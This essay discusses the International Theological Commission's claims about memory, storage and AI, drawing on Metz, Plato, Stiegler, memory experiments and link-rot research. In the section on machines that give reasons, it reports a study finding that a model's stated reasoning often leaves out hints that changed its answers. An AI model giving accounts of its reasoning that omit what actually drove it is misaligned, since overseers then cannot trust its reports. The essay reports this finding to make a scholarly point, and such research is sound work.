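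Other parallels with Metz are weaker evidence of his influence. In the lecture, he contrasted the biblical idea of time, which has an end and a goal, with Nietzsche's, which has neither. This resembles the complaint in paragraph 68 about "the lack of an end". Metz also called the new man a pilgrim without a destination and a nomad without a route, and the Commission writes in paragraph 79 that nomads have replaced pilgrims. But Metz said he had taken these descriptions from contemporary sociology. Zygmunt Bauman, whom the Commission also cites, used the figure of the pilgrim in the same way, so the Commission could have taken it from him.

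The statement in paragraph 68 that computers store data but do not remember has no such match in Metz's work. The Commission credits Metz with an insight about the loss of history, not with this statement. In *Facing the World*, he worried that biotechnology and neurotechnology would turn people into an unfinished experiment, but he did not mention computers. The statement would fit his distinction between anamnestic and technical reason, but that does not make him its source.

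The Commission also left out much of what made Metz's idea of memory distinctive. Paragraphs 65 to 75 do not mention Auschwitz. In them, memory mainly gives people an identity and a direction, whereas Metz wanted it to disturb them. The Commission's emphasis is closer to that of Schindler, in *Notes Toward the Definition of Memory*, a Catholic essay in which memory is the way people receive the treasures of their history and culture as a gift. Schindler's idea can conflict with Metz's. Manemann argues that historians who want to give their nation an unbroken, positive identity cannot face Auschwitz, because nobody can build such an identity on it. By his standard, a people could have a strong sense of its history and still suffer from cultural amnesia if it remembered only its own history.

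### A command and a rite

Metz and the Commission both draw on a much older practice. In the Hebrew Bible, God commands Israel to remember. Israelites must let their servants rest on the Sabbath because they remember that they were slaves in Egypt. At Passover, a father tells his son that he keeps the feast because of what God did for him when he left Egypt, although he may live many centuries after the exodus. The Passover liturgy tells Jews in every generation to regard themselves as having come out of Egypt. So the command requires people to place themselves inside the story and act on it, not just to know that it happened.

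The Bible can also command people to remember and to forget at the same time. In *Schuld und Unschuld des Vergessens*, Assmann (1998) discusses Amalek, a people who attacked the weakest of the Israelites on their way out of Egypt. God promises to wipe out the memory of Amalek, and tells Moses to write this promise in a book as a reminder. Assmann compares this to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who reportedly left himself a note to forget his servant Lampe. The example is also a warning, since Israel is to remember an injury in order to destroy the people who inflicted it. A dangerous memory in Metz's sense would have to include what Amalek suffered.

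Christians took over this way of remembering in the Eucharist. In Luke's Gospel and Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, Jesus tells his disciples at the Last Supper to repeat the meal "in remembrance of me". The Greek word for remembrance is *anamnesis*, which is also the name for the part of the eucharistic prayer, after Jesus's words over the bread and wine, in which the priest recalls Christ's death and resurrection. According to the *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, celebrating such a memorial not only recalls past events but makes them "in a certain way present and real". Paul adds that those who share the meal proclaim the Lord's death "until he comes". The rite joins a past event, a present act and an expected future, as the Commission does in its definition of memory.

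This gives the word "anamnestic" a stronger meaning for Catholics than for other readers. Someone who does not believe that the Mass makes Christ's sacrifice present can still see what a culture loses when nobody marks anniversaries or tells children where their family came from. But a church that remembers well at Mass may still neglect memory elsewhere. Manemann says his own Church has preserved its memory above all in the liturgy and has not cultivated it in public.

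### Habermas on whether reason remembers

Metz linked anamnestic reason to Jerusalem and contrasted it with Athens. In his view, Europeans learned from Israel to think by remembering, and from the Greeks to look for truths outside time and history. Tück suspects that Metz meant the contrast as a corrective. He notes that it can look crude to historians of philosophy, since Greek-speaking Jews were already combining the two traditions in antiquity.

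The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made a more basic objection in an essay whose title asks to whom anamnestic reason belongs. He replied that philosophy had not stayed Greek, because over many centuries philosophers had absorbed biblical ideas about freedom, the equal worth of every person and a history that can be saved or lost, and had turned them into arguments that people of any faith or none can assess. Philosophers had therefore already preserved much of what Metz accused them of forgetting. Tück reads Habermas's 2019 history of philosophy as a late answer to Metz, and says it goes further than Metz did in one respect, by paying more attention to ritual forms of remembrance older than language.

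Metz did not want to discard the Enlightenment, but he objected to treating reason purely as discourse, the exchange of arguments by which participants try to reach agreement. Only the living can take part in that exchange. Suppose the grandchildren of two villages agree, freely and after a fair discussion, never to mention a massacre again. Nobody present has a reason to object, yet the people who were murdered had no say. This is why Metz thought the authority of those who suffer comes before any agreement.

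A follower of Habermas could answer that a fair discussion has to consider the claims of the dead, and that somebody should speak for them. That seems right, but whoever speaks for them must first remember them, so good procedures cannot replace memory. The memory does not have to be religious, since a historian or a local memorial society can speak for the dead of the two villages as well as a priest can. Religion adds the hope that God will do justice to the dead themselves. Benjamin's friend Max Horkheimer put the secular view bluntly in a 1937 letter to him, writing that the slain really are slain.

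Habermas could agree with the Commission that the hope of a promised future came from Judaism and Christianity, and add that others have since inherited it. If they have, the decline of a culture of memory should worry unbelievers as much as Christians, and the Church cannot assume that it alone knows how to restore one.

### When history and memory conflict

In paragraph 68, the Commission writes of the "'anamnestic culture' of history" and of a lost sense of history, as if neither history nor memory could survive without the other. Two historians have argued that modern historical scholarship helped undermine living memory.

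In *Zakhor* (1982), whose title is Hebrew for "remember", Yosef Hayim Yerushalmi pointed out that for many centuries Jews wrote very little history but kept their past alive through prayers, fasts and festivals. These mattered more to them than an exact record of recent events. Modern Jewish historical scholarship began in the nineteenth century, when many Jews were drifting away from this religious life. Yerushalmi, himself a historian, thought that historians could correct a community's memories or study events it never cared to remember, but could not restore to people a past that guided how they lived.

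The French historian Pierre Nora made a similar argument about France in the 1980s, when he began to publish *Les Lieux de mémoire*, a collective study of the places and symbols in which the French remember their past. Nora described memory as alive, and changed by the groups that carry it without their noticing. He described history as a critical reconstruction of what no longer exists, and said that historians distrust memory. He thought the French had created so many "sites of memory", such as museums, monuments and anniversaries, because they no longer had *milieux de mémoire*, environments in which people remembered as part of everyday life. His main example was peasant life.

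The conflict can also be personal. In 1988 the Princeton historian Arno Mayer published a book that tied the murder of the Jews closely to Germany's war against the Soviet Union. In *Memory and History*, a republished speech, Mayer (2026) recalled that Jewish students began to boycott his undergraduate course the following year. In 1992 they invited him to speak on Holocaust Remembrance Day so that he could show in public that he was neither an antisemite nor a "revisionist". Mayer saw himself as practising history, but to the students he seemed to threaten a memory that they had a duty to protect.

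The Commission could reply that it means something more general than scholarship or tradition. Both historians and people who keep a tradition believe that the past was real, that it was different from the present, and that it still matters. In a closed present, people would lose interest in both scholarship and tradition. Ricoeur defended a similar view in *Memory, History, Forgetting* (2000), arguing that historians depend on the testimony of people who remember, and that memory needs historians to correct it.

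This is a fair reply, but it weakens the charge against digital culture. If Yerushalmi and Nora are right, living memory declined partly because of the discipline of history, which is older than the computer and which the Commission presumably wants to keep. The Commission also needs that discipline to answer the people it warns against in paragraph 70, who deny or rewrite the past. A community cannot refute them by remembering more fervently, because they can appeal to memories of their own. Refuting them takes documents, physical remains and testimony that historians have checked, and most of that evidence is available only because somebody stored it.

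## Why the document says computers store but do not remember

The International Theological Commission is rather dismissive of storage, though historians rely on stored evidence. In paragraph 68, it writes that living memories, and the traditions that grew from them, are giving way to the processing of data that people can retrieve at any time. It adds that computers "do not remember; they merely store data".

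Most people would accept that computers store but do not remember. The document's claim that data processing is replacing memory needs separate support, because it is about what people have stopped doing. A diary doesn't remember anything either, but nobody thinks that people who keep diaries forget their lives faster than others do.

### How remembering differs from storage

When a phone saves a photograph, it records a long string of ones and zeros. The storage has worked if the phone can later retrieve exactly the same string. Engineers can check this by computing a short code, called a checksum, from the file before and after storage. If even one digit has changed, the two codes will almost certainly differ, and the engineers will treat the change as an error.

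Human memory would constantly fail this check. In *Remembering* (1932), the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described giving people in Cambridge a Native American story about a battle involving ghosts and asking them to retell it after intervals ranging from minutes to years. They shortened it, turned canoes into boats, and dropped or explained away the ghosts. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story out of what they already understand. His readers got details wrong because they were trying to make sense of the story. A computer can copy it perfectly without anyone making sense of it.

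Remembering well also requires forgetting. In "Funes the Memorious" (1942), the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined a young man, Funes, who forgets nothing after a fall from a horse. Funes can reconstruct an entire day, but it takes him another entire day. The narrator suspects that Funes cannot really think, because thinking means ignoring differences. Telling a family story also requires leaving out nearly everything that happened.

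Memories can also oblige people to act. A woman who remembers promising her dying brother that she would look after his children has a reason to do so, but a server that stores a scan of her letter to him has no obligation to them. The biblical commands to remember also require people to act.

The Commission does not set out these differences in paragraph 68. It comes closest in paragraph 41, where it discusses a future artificial intelligence that could match human intelligence in general. There it calls any knowledge a threat if it dispenses with the body and with "relational knowledge which is transmitted from generation to generation". By passing on this relational knowledge, education helps people work out who they are and what part they have to play in the world. The Commission does not connect this to stored data, but the point explains why an archive that held everything a grandmother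 knew would still lack her relationship with the grandchildren she taught.

### A family's photographs in three places

In an invented example, Amra fled a Bosnian town under shellfire in 1992 with two small children and eleven photographs. Every April she opens the album of these photographs at the table and tells the family how she and the children got out. While the grandchildren are small, the story is mostly about a goat on the bus. When they are older, she explains why she always turned one page so quickly. It shows the neighbour who drove them to the last checkpoint, went back for his mother and did not survive. Her son insists the car was green, and her daughter says there were two cars. Every year the family sends money to the neighbour's widow.

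Then the daughter scans the photographs and puts them in a cloud folder. This is clearly better storage, because a fire could have destroyed the album and cousins in Sweden can now see the pictures. But a file called IMG_0412 contains nothing about the neighbour, and once everyone has the folder, nobody needs to fetch the album in April.

Three years later, the grandson's phone shows him one of the pictures as a "memory", set to music, between pictures of a beach holiday and a dog. It appears in October because the software used the scan date as the photograph's date. He sees a man beside a car, does not know who he is, and swipes to the next picture.

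The images are the same in all three places. The grandson lacks Amra's account of them, as he would if the album had stayed in a drawer. The computer's inability to remember therefore cannot have caused this loss, because the album could not remember either. Moving the photographs removed the occasion for Amra to talk about them and left software to determine when someone would see them. By saying "merely", the Commission overlooks that software. A phone that picks out photographs for an anniversary does more than store them, although it selects them by date and face, not by what the family owes the man in the picture.

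The story could also end with the grandson ringing Amra to ask who the man was, and then the notice would have served the same purpose as the album. The technology doesn't prevent this, but it can only happen if he is curious and she is still alive.

### Plato's complaint about writing

Plato described a similar worry in the *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from around 370 BC. Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who has invented writing and recommends it to King Thamus as a drug for memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who learn to write will stop exercising their memory because they will rely on external marks, and that they will seem to know a great deal while knowing little. He calls writing a drug for reminding, not for memory. Socrates then compares written words to figures in a painting, which look alive but cannot answer questions. Written words, too, can only repeat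 the same thing.

Defenders of new technology like this story because Thamus seems to have been very wrong. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews evidence on AI and human judgement, people do not generally think that literacy has diminished human cognition. We can also read the complaint today only because Plato wrote it down.

Thamus was partly right, though. In the 1930s, the American scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded epic singers in Yugoslavia who could compose thousands of lines as they sang. Lord reported in *The Singer of Tales* (1960) that singers who began to learn fixed texts from printed books lost this ability. Literate societies lost a skill and gained libraries, which most people would consider a good trade-off, but later trade-offs will not necessarily be as good.

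Plato's story is consistent with the distinction between storage and memory, since Thamus draws the same distinction between reminding and remembering. But the story counts against the Commission's suggestion that recent technology created the problem. Christians have passed on their past in a written book for most of two thousand years. They kept that past alive by reading the book aloud, arguing about it and trying to live by it, so a tradition can survive on stored text if people keep using the text together.

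### Can a notebook be part of someone's memory?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned whether memory has to be inside the head. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), they imagined two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's brain does for her, so if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, Otto believed it before he opened the notebook.

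Clark and Chalmers thought Otto's notebook counted because he consults it constantly, can easily get at the information, trusts it without hesitation, and accepted each entry when he wrote it. They doubted that the internet would meet these conditions for most people, but thought some files on a person's own computer might.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, the Commission is wrong to set stored data against living memory, because data can be part of someone's memory. But Otto's notebook remembers nothing by itself and counts as memory only because he uses it, so they could still agree that computers do not remember. Amra's folder would not be part of her grandson's memory, since he never opens it. It might become part of Amra's if she began to forget and relied on captions she had written herself. Even then, the captions would help her recall the neighbour's name more easily than her gratitude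 to him.

The work of the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) provides a stronger objection to the wording of paragraph 68. In *Technics and Time* (1994–2001), he argued that human memory has always depended on things outside the body. What one animal learns is mostly lost when it dies, but people inherit tools, buildings and records from people they never met, which gives them a past they did not live through. Stiegler called such records "tertiary retention", adding to two kinds of memory described by the philosopher Edmund Husserl. The first is keeping hold of the note one has just heard in a melody, and the second is recalling the whole melody the next day.

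On this account, living memory has always relied on storage, so computers did not replace a memory that worked without it. Amra tells her story with an album, and a priest recalls Christ's death by reading from a printed book. If the Commission objected to people keeping their memories outside themselves, it would have to object to these practices too.

Stiegler was also wary of digital culture, however. The Greek word that Plato's characters use for writing, *pharmakon*, can mean either a remedy or a poison, and Stiegler thought that every technology of memory was both. He worried that industries were taking control of the records through which people come to have a past. He thought the important question was who selects from these records, and for what purpose. In Amra's family, a company's software now selects from them, and the company profits when people keep looking at their phones.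 The Commission could accept all this and would have to give up only its contrast between memory and data. In paragraph 42, it already warns about commercial interests in the media, and it could have repeated the warning here.

### How computers came to have "memory"

The media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun supports the Commission's distinction on secular grounds. In *The Enduring Ephemeral, or the Future Is a Memory*, Chun (2008) argues that digital media seem new largely because people confuse memory with storage. Memory constantly degenerates, while people expect storage to keep things as they are. Because they call storage "memory", they expect a permanent archive from machines that cannot provide one.

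Chun traces part of the confusion to the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first modern computers. He borrowed a simplified model of nerve cells from the scientists Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and at first compared computer memory to human neurons. Later, after working with computers, he supposed that living things must also have a separate organ for memory. People who had described computers as if they remembered could now also describe brains as if they stored files. The Commission's reminder is therefore useful for thinking about brains as well as computers.

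However, Chun disagrees with the Commission about how long data last. Her phrase "enduring ephemeral" refers to digital material that seems permanent but keeps decaying or disappearing. The Commission assumes that data are permanent when it writes that people can retrieve them at any time.

### Experiments on saving and forgetting

These philosophical arguments cannot settle whether people remember less when a computer stores things for them. The best-known experiments on this question are in *Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011). In one of them, participants read forty pieces of trivia, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each one into a computer. The half who believed the computer would erase what they typed remembered more of the facts than the half who believed it would save them. In another experiment, 34 students typed thirty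 facts, and after each one the computer showed them which of six folders it had saved the fact in. They remembered the folders better than the facts.

Sparrow and colleagues concluded that the internet has become a form of transactive memory, in which people rely on others to know things and remember only whom to ask. Couples do this when one partner keeps track of birthdays and the other of bills. The British Psychological Society pointed out in its report that the experiments did not involve the internet. People might have forgotten just as much after writing the facts in a notebook or telling them to a friend. If so, the experiments support Thamus's warning about writing as much as they support the Commission.

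The paper became a well-known case of failed replication. Camerer and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments with samples that were on average about five times as large as the originals. According to *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, the result from Sparrow's paper went in the original direction but was too weak to distinguish from chance. The p-value was 0.26 in the first round of data and 0.45 with both rounds combined, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

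But Camerer and colleagues had repeated only the paper's first experiment, in which Sparrow's team tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, by measuring how quickly they could name the colour of words such as "Google". A later replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, covered the same experiment. Neither team tested whether people forget what they expect a computer to save. The psychologists Joyce Schooler and Benjamin Storm did so in 2021, and found that people remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to trust the saving process.

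Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined the results of many studies of intensive internet searching. The effect on memory was stronger on phones than on computers, and weaker in people who already knew more. The second finding suggests that stored records do least harm to people who have learned a good deal without them, such as a grandchild who has heard Amra's story ten times and leaves the details in a folder.

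Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined more steeply over three years. It also cites a 2025 study that linked using digital technology to a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Both findings are correlations, and people whose memory is failing may well give up on new devices, so the second finding offers only limited reassurance.

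All this research is about what individuals can recall, whereas the Commission is concerned with the memory of a people. The citizens of a country could all have excellent memories for trivia and still know nothing about its last war. In *Memory*, an essay on the word's use in digital culture, Schrag warns against conflating individual memory, cultural memory, history, storage media and the archive.

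### The essay-writing study in note 57

The Commission cites one experiment on technology and memory, in note 57 to paragraph 46, not in paragraph 68. In paragraph 46, the Commission warns that AI may limit human knowledge to the kinds that AI can process, with serious effects in schools and universities. The note refers to "various recent studies by MIT" but names only *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025).

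The researchers recruited 60 adults from five universities around Boston and reported results for 54, divided equally into three groups. One group wrote short essays using ChatGPT as their only source, the second could search the web without AI answers, and the third had no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions while wearing a cap that recorded their brain's electrical activity. Those without tools showed the strongest connections between brain regions, and those with ChatGPT showed the weakest. After each essay, an interviewer asked participants to quote a sentence from it without looking.

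Kosmyna and colleagues reported how many of the eighteen people in each group could not give a correct quotation:

| Session | ChatGPT | Web search | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The result from the first session is striking, and newspapers made much of the study, but participants did not know then that anyone would ask for a quotation. In the second session they did know, and fourteen of the eighteen ChatGPT users managed to give one. One of them complained that long sentences were hard to memorise, which suggests that at least some people prepared for the question. The ChatGPT users were still able to remember, but ChatGPT had let them finish an essay without paying much attention to it, and they paid more attention once they had a reason.

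The web search column matters more for paragraph 68. People in that group were retrieving stored data, the practice the Commission complains about, and they could quote their essays about as well as people who had no tools. As far as this study shows, looking things up did not harm memory, but people had trouble quoting their essays when software wrote the sentences.

The study also has serious weaknesses. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also argued that reciting one sentence is a poor test of learning. The interviewers had asked participants to summarise their arguments, which would have been a better test, but the researchers did not report the answers. The analysis of the brain recordings involved up to a thousand statistical tests,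 and Stanković and colleagues could not tell how strictly the researchers had corrected for running so many. Without such a correction, some results would look significant by chance.

Only eighteen people came to an optional fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote without help and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had practised without tools. However, everyone was rewriting an earlier essay, so familiarity with the topic may have affected the result. Kosmyna said in a *Nature* article, republished by Scientific American as *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that the study could not show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term. The Commission's note leaves out these limitations.

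Other researchers have since reported similar losses. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 computer science students who solved three programming problems with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better code, scoring 89 per cent against 69, but remembered less about it. They scored 41 per cent against 53 on a test straight afterwards, and 39 against 52 two days later. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had probably taken in less to begin with. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier study of beginner programmers in which AI help made no significant difference to what they retained, immediately or after a week.

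*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, cites some evidence on a much larger scale, from an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges between students and a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained.

The loss seems to depend on how people use the software. In an experiment described in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), some people received prompts to reflect on their thinking while they wrote with AI. About three days later, 65 per cent of them recalled the topic of their first task, compared with 46 per cent of the others. The prompted group also did better on a second task, when they no longer had the prompts. Only 159 people answered the follow-up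 survey for both tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the finding fits the quotation results, in which people remembered more once something made them attend to their work.

Together, the experiments reasonably support the claim that people who hand over the work of composing something tend to remember less of it, at least for a few days and when nothing prompts them to try. The studies did not test memory of events in the participants' families or countries. A grandson who asks a language model to write Amra's story for a school project may well forget it sooner than one who writes it himself, but this is an inference from programming exercises and essays on loyalty and happiness.

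### How long stored data last

Data stored on the web often become unavailable, though the Commission expects them to be there whenever someone wants them. For the Pew Research Center report *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) sampled pages that had existed in each year from 2013 to 2023 and tried to open them in October 2023. They found that 38 per cent of the pages from 2013 were no longer accessible, as were 8 per cent of those from 2023 and a quarter of those from the whole period. In most cases the website still worked, but someone had deleted or moved the page.

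Pew's researchers also checked the links on existing pages. ISSN's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) reports that they found at least one broken link on 21 per cent of government pages and 23 per cent of news pages. They also found that 54 per cent of Wikipedia articles had a dead link in their references, so a reader trying to check a claim's source would often fail. Nearly a fifth of posts on Twitter disappeared within months.

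These figures probably understate the problem. The blog post *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024) distinguishes link rot, when an address stops working, from content drift, when it still works but leads to something different. Pew counted vanished pages but not rewritten ones. Readers may not notice that a page has been rewritten, because they see no error message.

UNESCO had warned of this in 2003. Its charter on digital heritage, quoted in *A Cultural Memory of the Digital Age?* (Haux, Maget Dominicé and Raspotnig, 2020), describes digital materials as "frequently ephemeral" and says that they need deliberate maintenance. Hardware and software go out of date, and someone has to pay for copying the files to new systems. Parchment can survive for centuries in a dry, forgotten cupboard, but a digital file rarely survives such neglect. Google, for example, reserves the right to delete a personal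 account, including its photographs, after two years without use. If Amra's daughter died and nobody else signed in, the folder could disappear while the album was still in its drawer.

The Slovak outlet Statement misreported paragraph 68 as a complaint about information that "appears and disappears", but that description fits the web better than the Commission's own. If digital storage is fragile, the Commission's argument is stronger in one way, because a society that relies on it instead of other ways of remembering could lose the record as well as the memory. However, the loss of much of the web's own past also weakens the picture of a present overloaded with data from every period.

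People deliberately saved most of what survives from the early web. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, keeps dated copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine, and in October 2025 it announced that it had saved a trillion of them. A page that has vanished from its original address may therefore still exist in the archive, and Pew's figures do not account for archived copies.

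AI has made this work harder. AI companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, and some publishers fear that these companies will take their articles from the Archive without paying. In August 2025 Reddit said it would stop the Wayback Machine from copying most of its pages because AI companies had been collecting its data there. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported in January 2026 that The Guardian had restricted the Archive's access to its articles and that The New York Times was blocking the Archive's software altogether.

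The publishers have a reasonable complaint, since they pay for journalism that others use for free. But a newspaper's own website is a poor substitute for an independent copy, because the publisher can change it at any time. Libraries hold printed newspapers from 1926 that no editor can now alter. A historian who wants to know what a newspaper published online on a particular morning in 2026 may have to rely on the publisher's version.

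## Correlation in place of explanation, and all periods side by side

To read a newspaper article from 2016, someone needs a stored copy and a way to find it among billions of other pages. In paragraph 68, the International Theological Commission objects that the internet makes things findable by calculating probabilities rather than by seeking "hypotheses of understanding or explanation". In paragraph 46, the Commission extends this to knowledge in general, where it says correlations and success rates replace theories.

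This describes early Google quite accurately. In 1998 its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described a method of ranking pages by imagining a surfer who clicks on links at random and occasionally jumps to a new page. A page's score is the probability of finding the surfer there. A page about the causes of the First World War ranks high if many well-linked pages link to it, and the calculation doesn't take into account what caused the war.

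The Commission compares a search engine with a history book, but a library catalogue would be a fairer comparison. A catalogue doesn't explain events or arrange them in historical order either, and an alphabetical encyclopedia also puts different periods side by side. People use an index to find explanations that someone else has written. The Commission makes a more serious claim in paragraph 46, that correlation replaces theory in producing knowledge as well as in finding it.

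### The "end of theory" debate

Chris Anderson, an enthusiast, made the best-known version of that claim in *The End of Theory* (2008), an essay for Wired, the technology magazine he edited. He began with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful, and replied that companies like Google no longer had to settle for wrong models, or for models at all. He argued that Google could match advertisements to pages without knowing anything about either. Newser's *Google's Data Avalanche Trumps Scientific Method* (2008) quoted his question, "Who knows why people do what they do?" Anderson thought it was enough that people did it and that companies could measure it.

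Anderson thought science would change in the same way. His example was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and found signs of thousands of unknown species without knowing what most of them looked like or how they lived. Anderson knew that scientists learn to distinguish correlation from causation, but he argued that with enough data, correlation would be sufficient.

The Commission does not cite Anderson, though paragraph 46 reads almost like a summary of his essay. Anderson welcomed the end of theory, while the Commission fears it, and neither spends much time on whether it is happening.

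Scientists replied within days. CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, called the essay "a new low point" for Wired. A more useful reply, *What Good is a Theory?* by the physicist Sean Carroll (2008), pointed out that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would generate about 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data a second and store about 15 petabytes a year. Physicists would therefore keep in a year about as much data as the machine generates in a second and a half. They have to choose quickly which collisions to record, and they cannot do that without some theory of which ones might matter. Carroll also thought that a science that only predicted would have given up its purpose, which he took to be understanding.

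Others conceded part of Anderson's case. The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed that there was a trade-off, since a model fills the gaps between data and matters less as the gaps get smaller. A chemist's blog post, also called *The End of Theory* (2008), gave an example from nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for working out the structure of molecules. Chemists can predict a carbon atom's signal by looking up atoms with similar surroundings in a database, without deriving the answer from theory. The blogger still objected to the title, because there is more to the scientific method than making theories.

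Google soon supplied a test when it launched Flu Trends in late 2008. The service estimated how many Americans had flu from what people typed into the search box. According to *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, Google's engineers had searched 50 million search terms for the best matches to only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by accident, and the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is also played in winter. Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic and later overestimated flu in 100 out of 108 weeks. Its correlations had held while people searched in a certain way, and nobody had a theory of why they searched that would have predicted a change.

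Two things are correlated if knowing about one helps to predict the other. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, but forcing the needle back up will not prevent it. To explain the storm, one has to know what would have happened if something had been different, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed that data cannot settle this without some assumptions about what causes what. Likewise, a historian who says that the price of bread helped bring about the French Revolution is making a claim about what might have happened if bread had been cheap, which even a perfect correlation between prices and riots would not establish.

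### Machines that give reasons

The Commission describes AI as if it were a larger Flu Trends. It writes in paragraph 36 that AI manages data "on a statistical basis", finds correlations and proposes decisions. That was a fair description of most AI in 2008 and still fits the software that recommends films. Language models, too, learn by predicting which word comes next.

But the way a system learns does not determine what it can produce. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Since then, AI systems have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. A calculation of probabilities may have suggested each line of such a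 proof, but the line still has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the checker rejects the proof if it contains a single mistake. The Commission's statement that it is "no longer a question of developing theories" was doubtful when the document appeared in March 2026, and is now wrong about a large part of AI research.

Mathematicians can study a proof that runs to millions of lines, shorten it and find the idea in it, which nobody could do with the basketball searches. Such a proof may still show that something is true without explaining why. Mathematicians made this complaint in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. Their computer had to check well over a thousand arrangements, and many readers felt they understood no better why the result was true.

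History is harder, because no program can check an account of why the Roman Republic fell. A language model can set out causes, weigh them and answer objections, but its stated reasons may not be what led it to its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model then but an old one now, the model mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time. People also invent reasons after the fact, so historians check an argument against its sources, whoever made it, and they can do the same with a model's argument. They can no longer reasonably say that computers offer them only correlations.

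### Causes and meaning

According to paragraph 68, people now think that analysing data has superseded questions about both "the explanatory cause" and "a founding meaning". AI has made much more difference to questions about causes than to questions about meaning. In paragraph 28 the Commission quotes Benedict XVI's warning that people absorbed in technology attend to "how" questions and neglect the "why" questions behind human activity. A language model can explain how the war reached Amra's town in 1992, with dates and references. Her family also wants to know what they owe the neighbour who drove them to the checkpoint and did not survive, and more information about the war won't answer that question.

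In paragraph 46 the Commission fears that people will dismiss such questions as irrelevant, or treat them as matters of taste, because AI cannot process them. An Italian commentary on the document, Scandroglio's *L'intelligenza artificiale, una conoscenza amputata e di parte* (2026), expresses this fear in its title, which calls AI an "amputated" and partisan form of knowledge. This limitation is not obvious from how people use AI, though. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so that share comes to over 300 million a week. Not all of these were about the meaning of life, but people plainly do put such questions to AI and receive answers.

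The worry still holds in a different form, because someone given a clear, well-sourced account of why a massacre happened may feel there is nothing left to ask. If so, the danger comes from good explanations, and AI that explains well would make it worse. This would fit Benedict's warning better than anything in paragraph 68 about probability. It would also apply to good history teachers, which suggests that the remedy is to keep asking the further question rather than distrust the explanation.

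### Whose phrase is "spatialisation of the world"?

The Commission's second claim is that computers can move different times "into the space of an indefinite contemporaneity", which leads to "what has been described as a spatialisation of the world". The Commission does not say who described it this way. The paragraph's note names Bauman and Metz, but it is attached to an earlier sentence.

The French philosopher Henri Bergson is the obvious candidate for the source of the word. In *Time and Free Will* (1889), he argued that people picture time as a line on which moments lie side by side. Time as people live it is more like a melody, in which each note gets its character from the ones before. Bergson thought that anyone who imagined the notes laid out in a row had replaced time with space. He was criticizing clock time and psychologists' attempts to measure feelings. He thought people had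 pictured time this way for as long as they had been counting, so he cannot be the source of the idea that computers caused it.

A 1984 essay on postmodernism by the American critic Fredric Jameson is closer in meaning. He argued that categories of space now dominated daily life and culture, as categories of time once had. People could no longer connect their past and future into a coherent experience, and the past had become a huge collection of images to imitate. Jameson, a Marxist, blamed this on a stage of capitalism. Michel Foucault had already said in a 1967 lecture that the present might be above all an age of space, in which things exist side by side.

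Other parts of the passage are very close to Metz, the Commission's acknowledged source on the loss of history, though he does not use the image of space in the same way. His 2007 talk does not mention computers, but in *¿Qué pasó con Dios? ¿Qué pasó con el hombre?*, an essay from the later 1980s, he recalled that Time magazine had put a robot on its cover as man of the year. He described it as a computerised intelligence that can no longer remember because it is in no danger of forgetting. The essay also contains the line about memory and experiment that reappears in paragraph 70, so the statement that computers "do not remember" probably comes from Metz.

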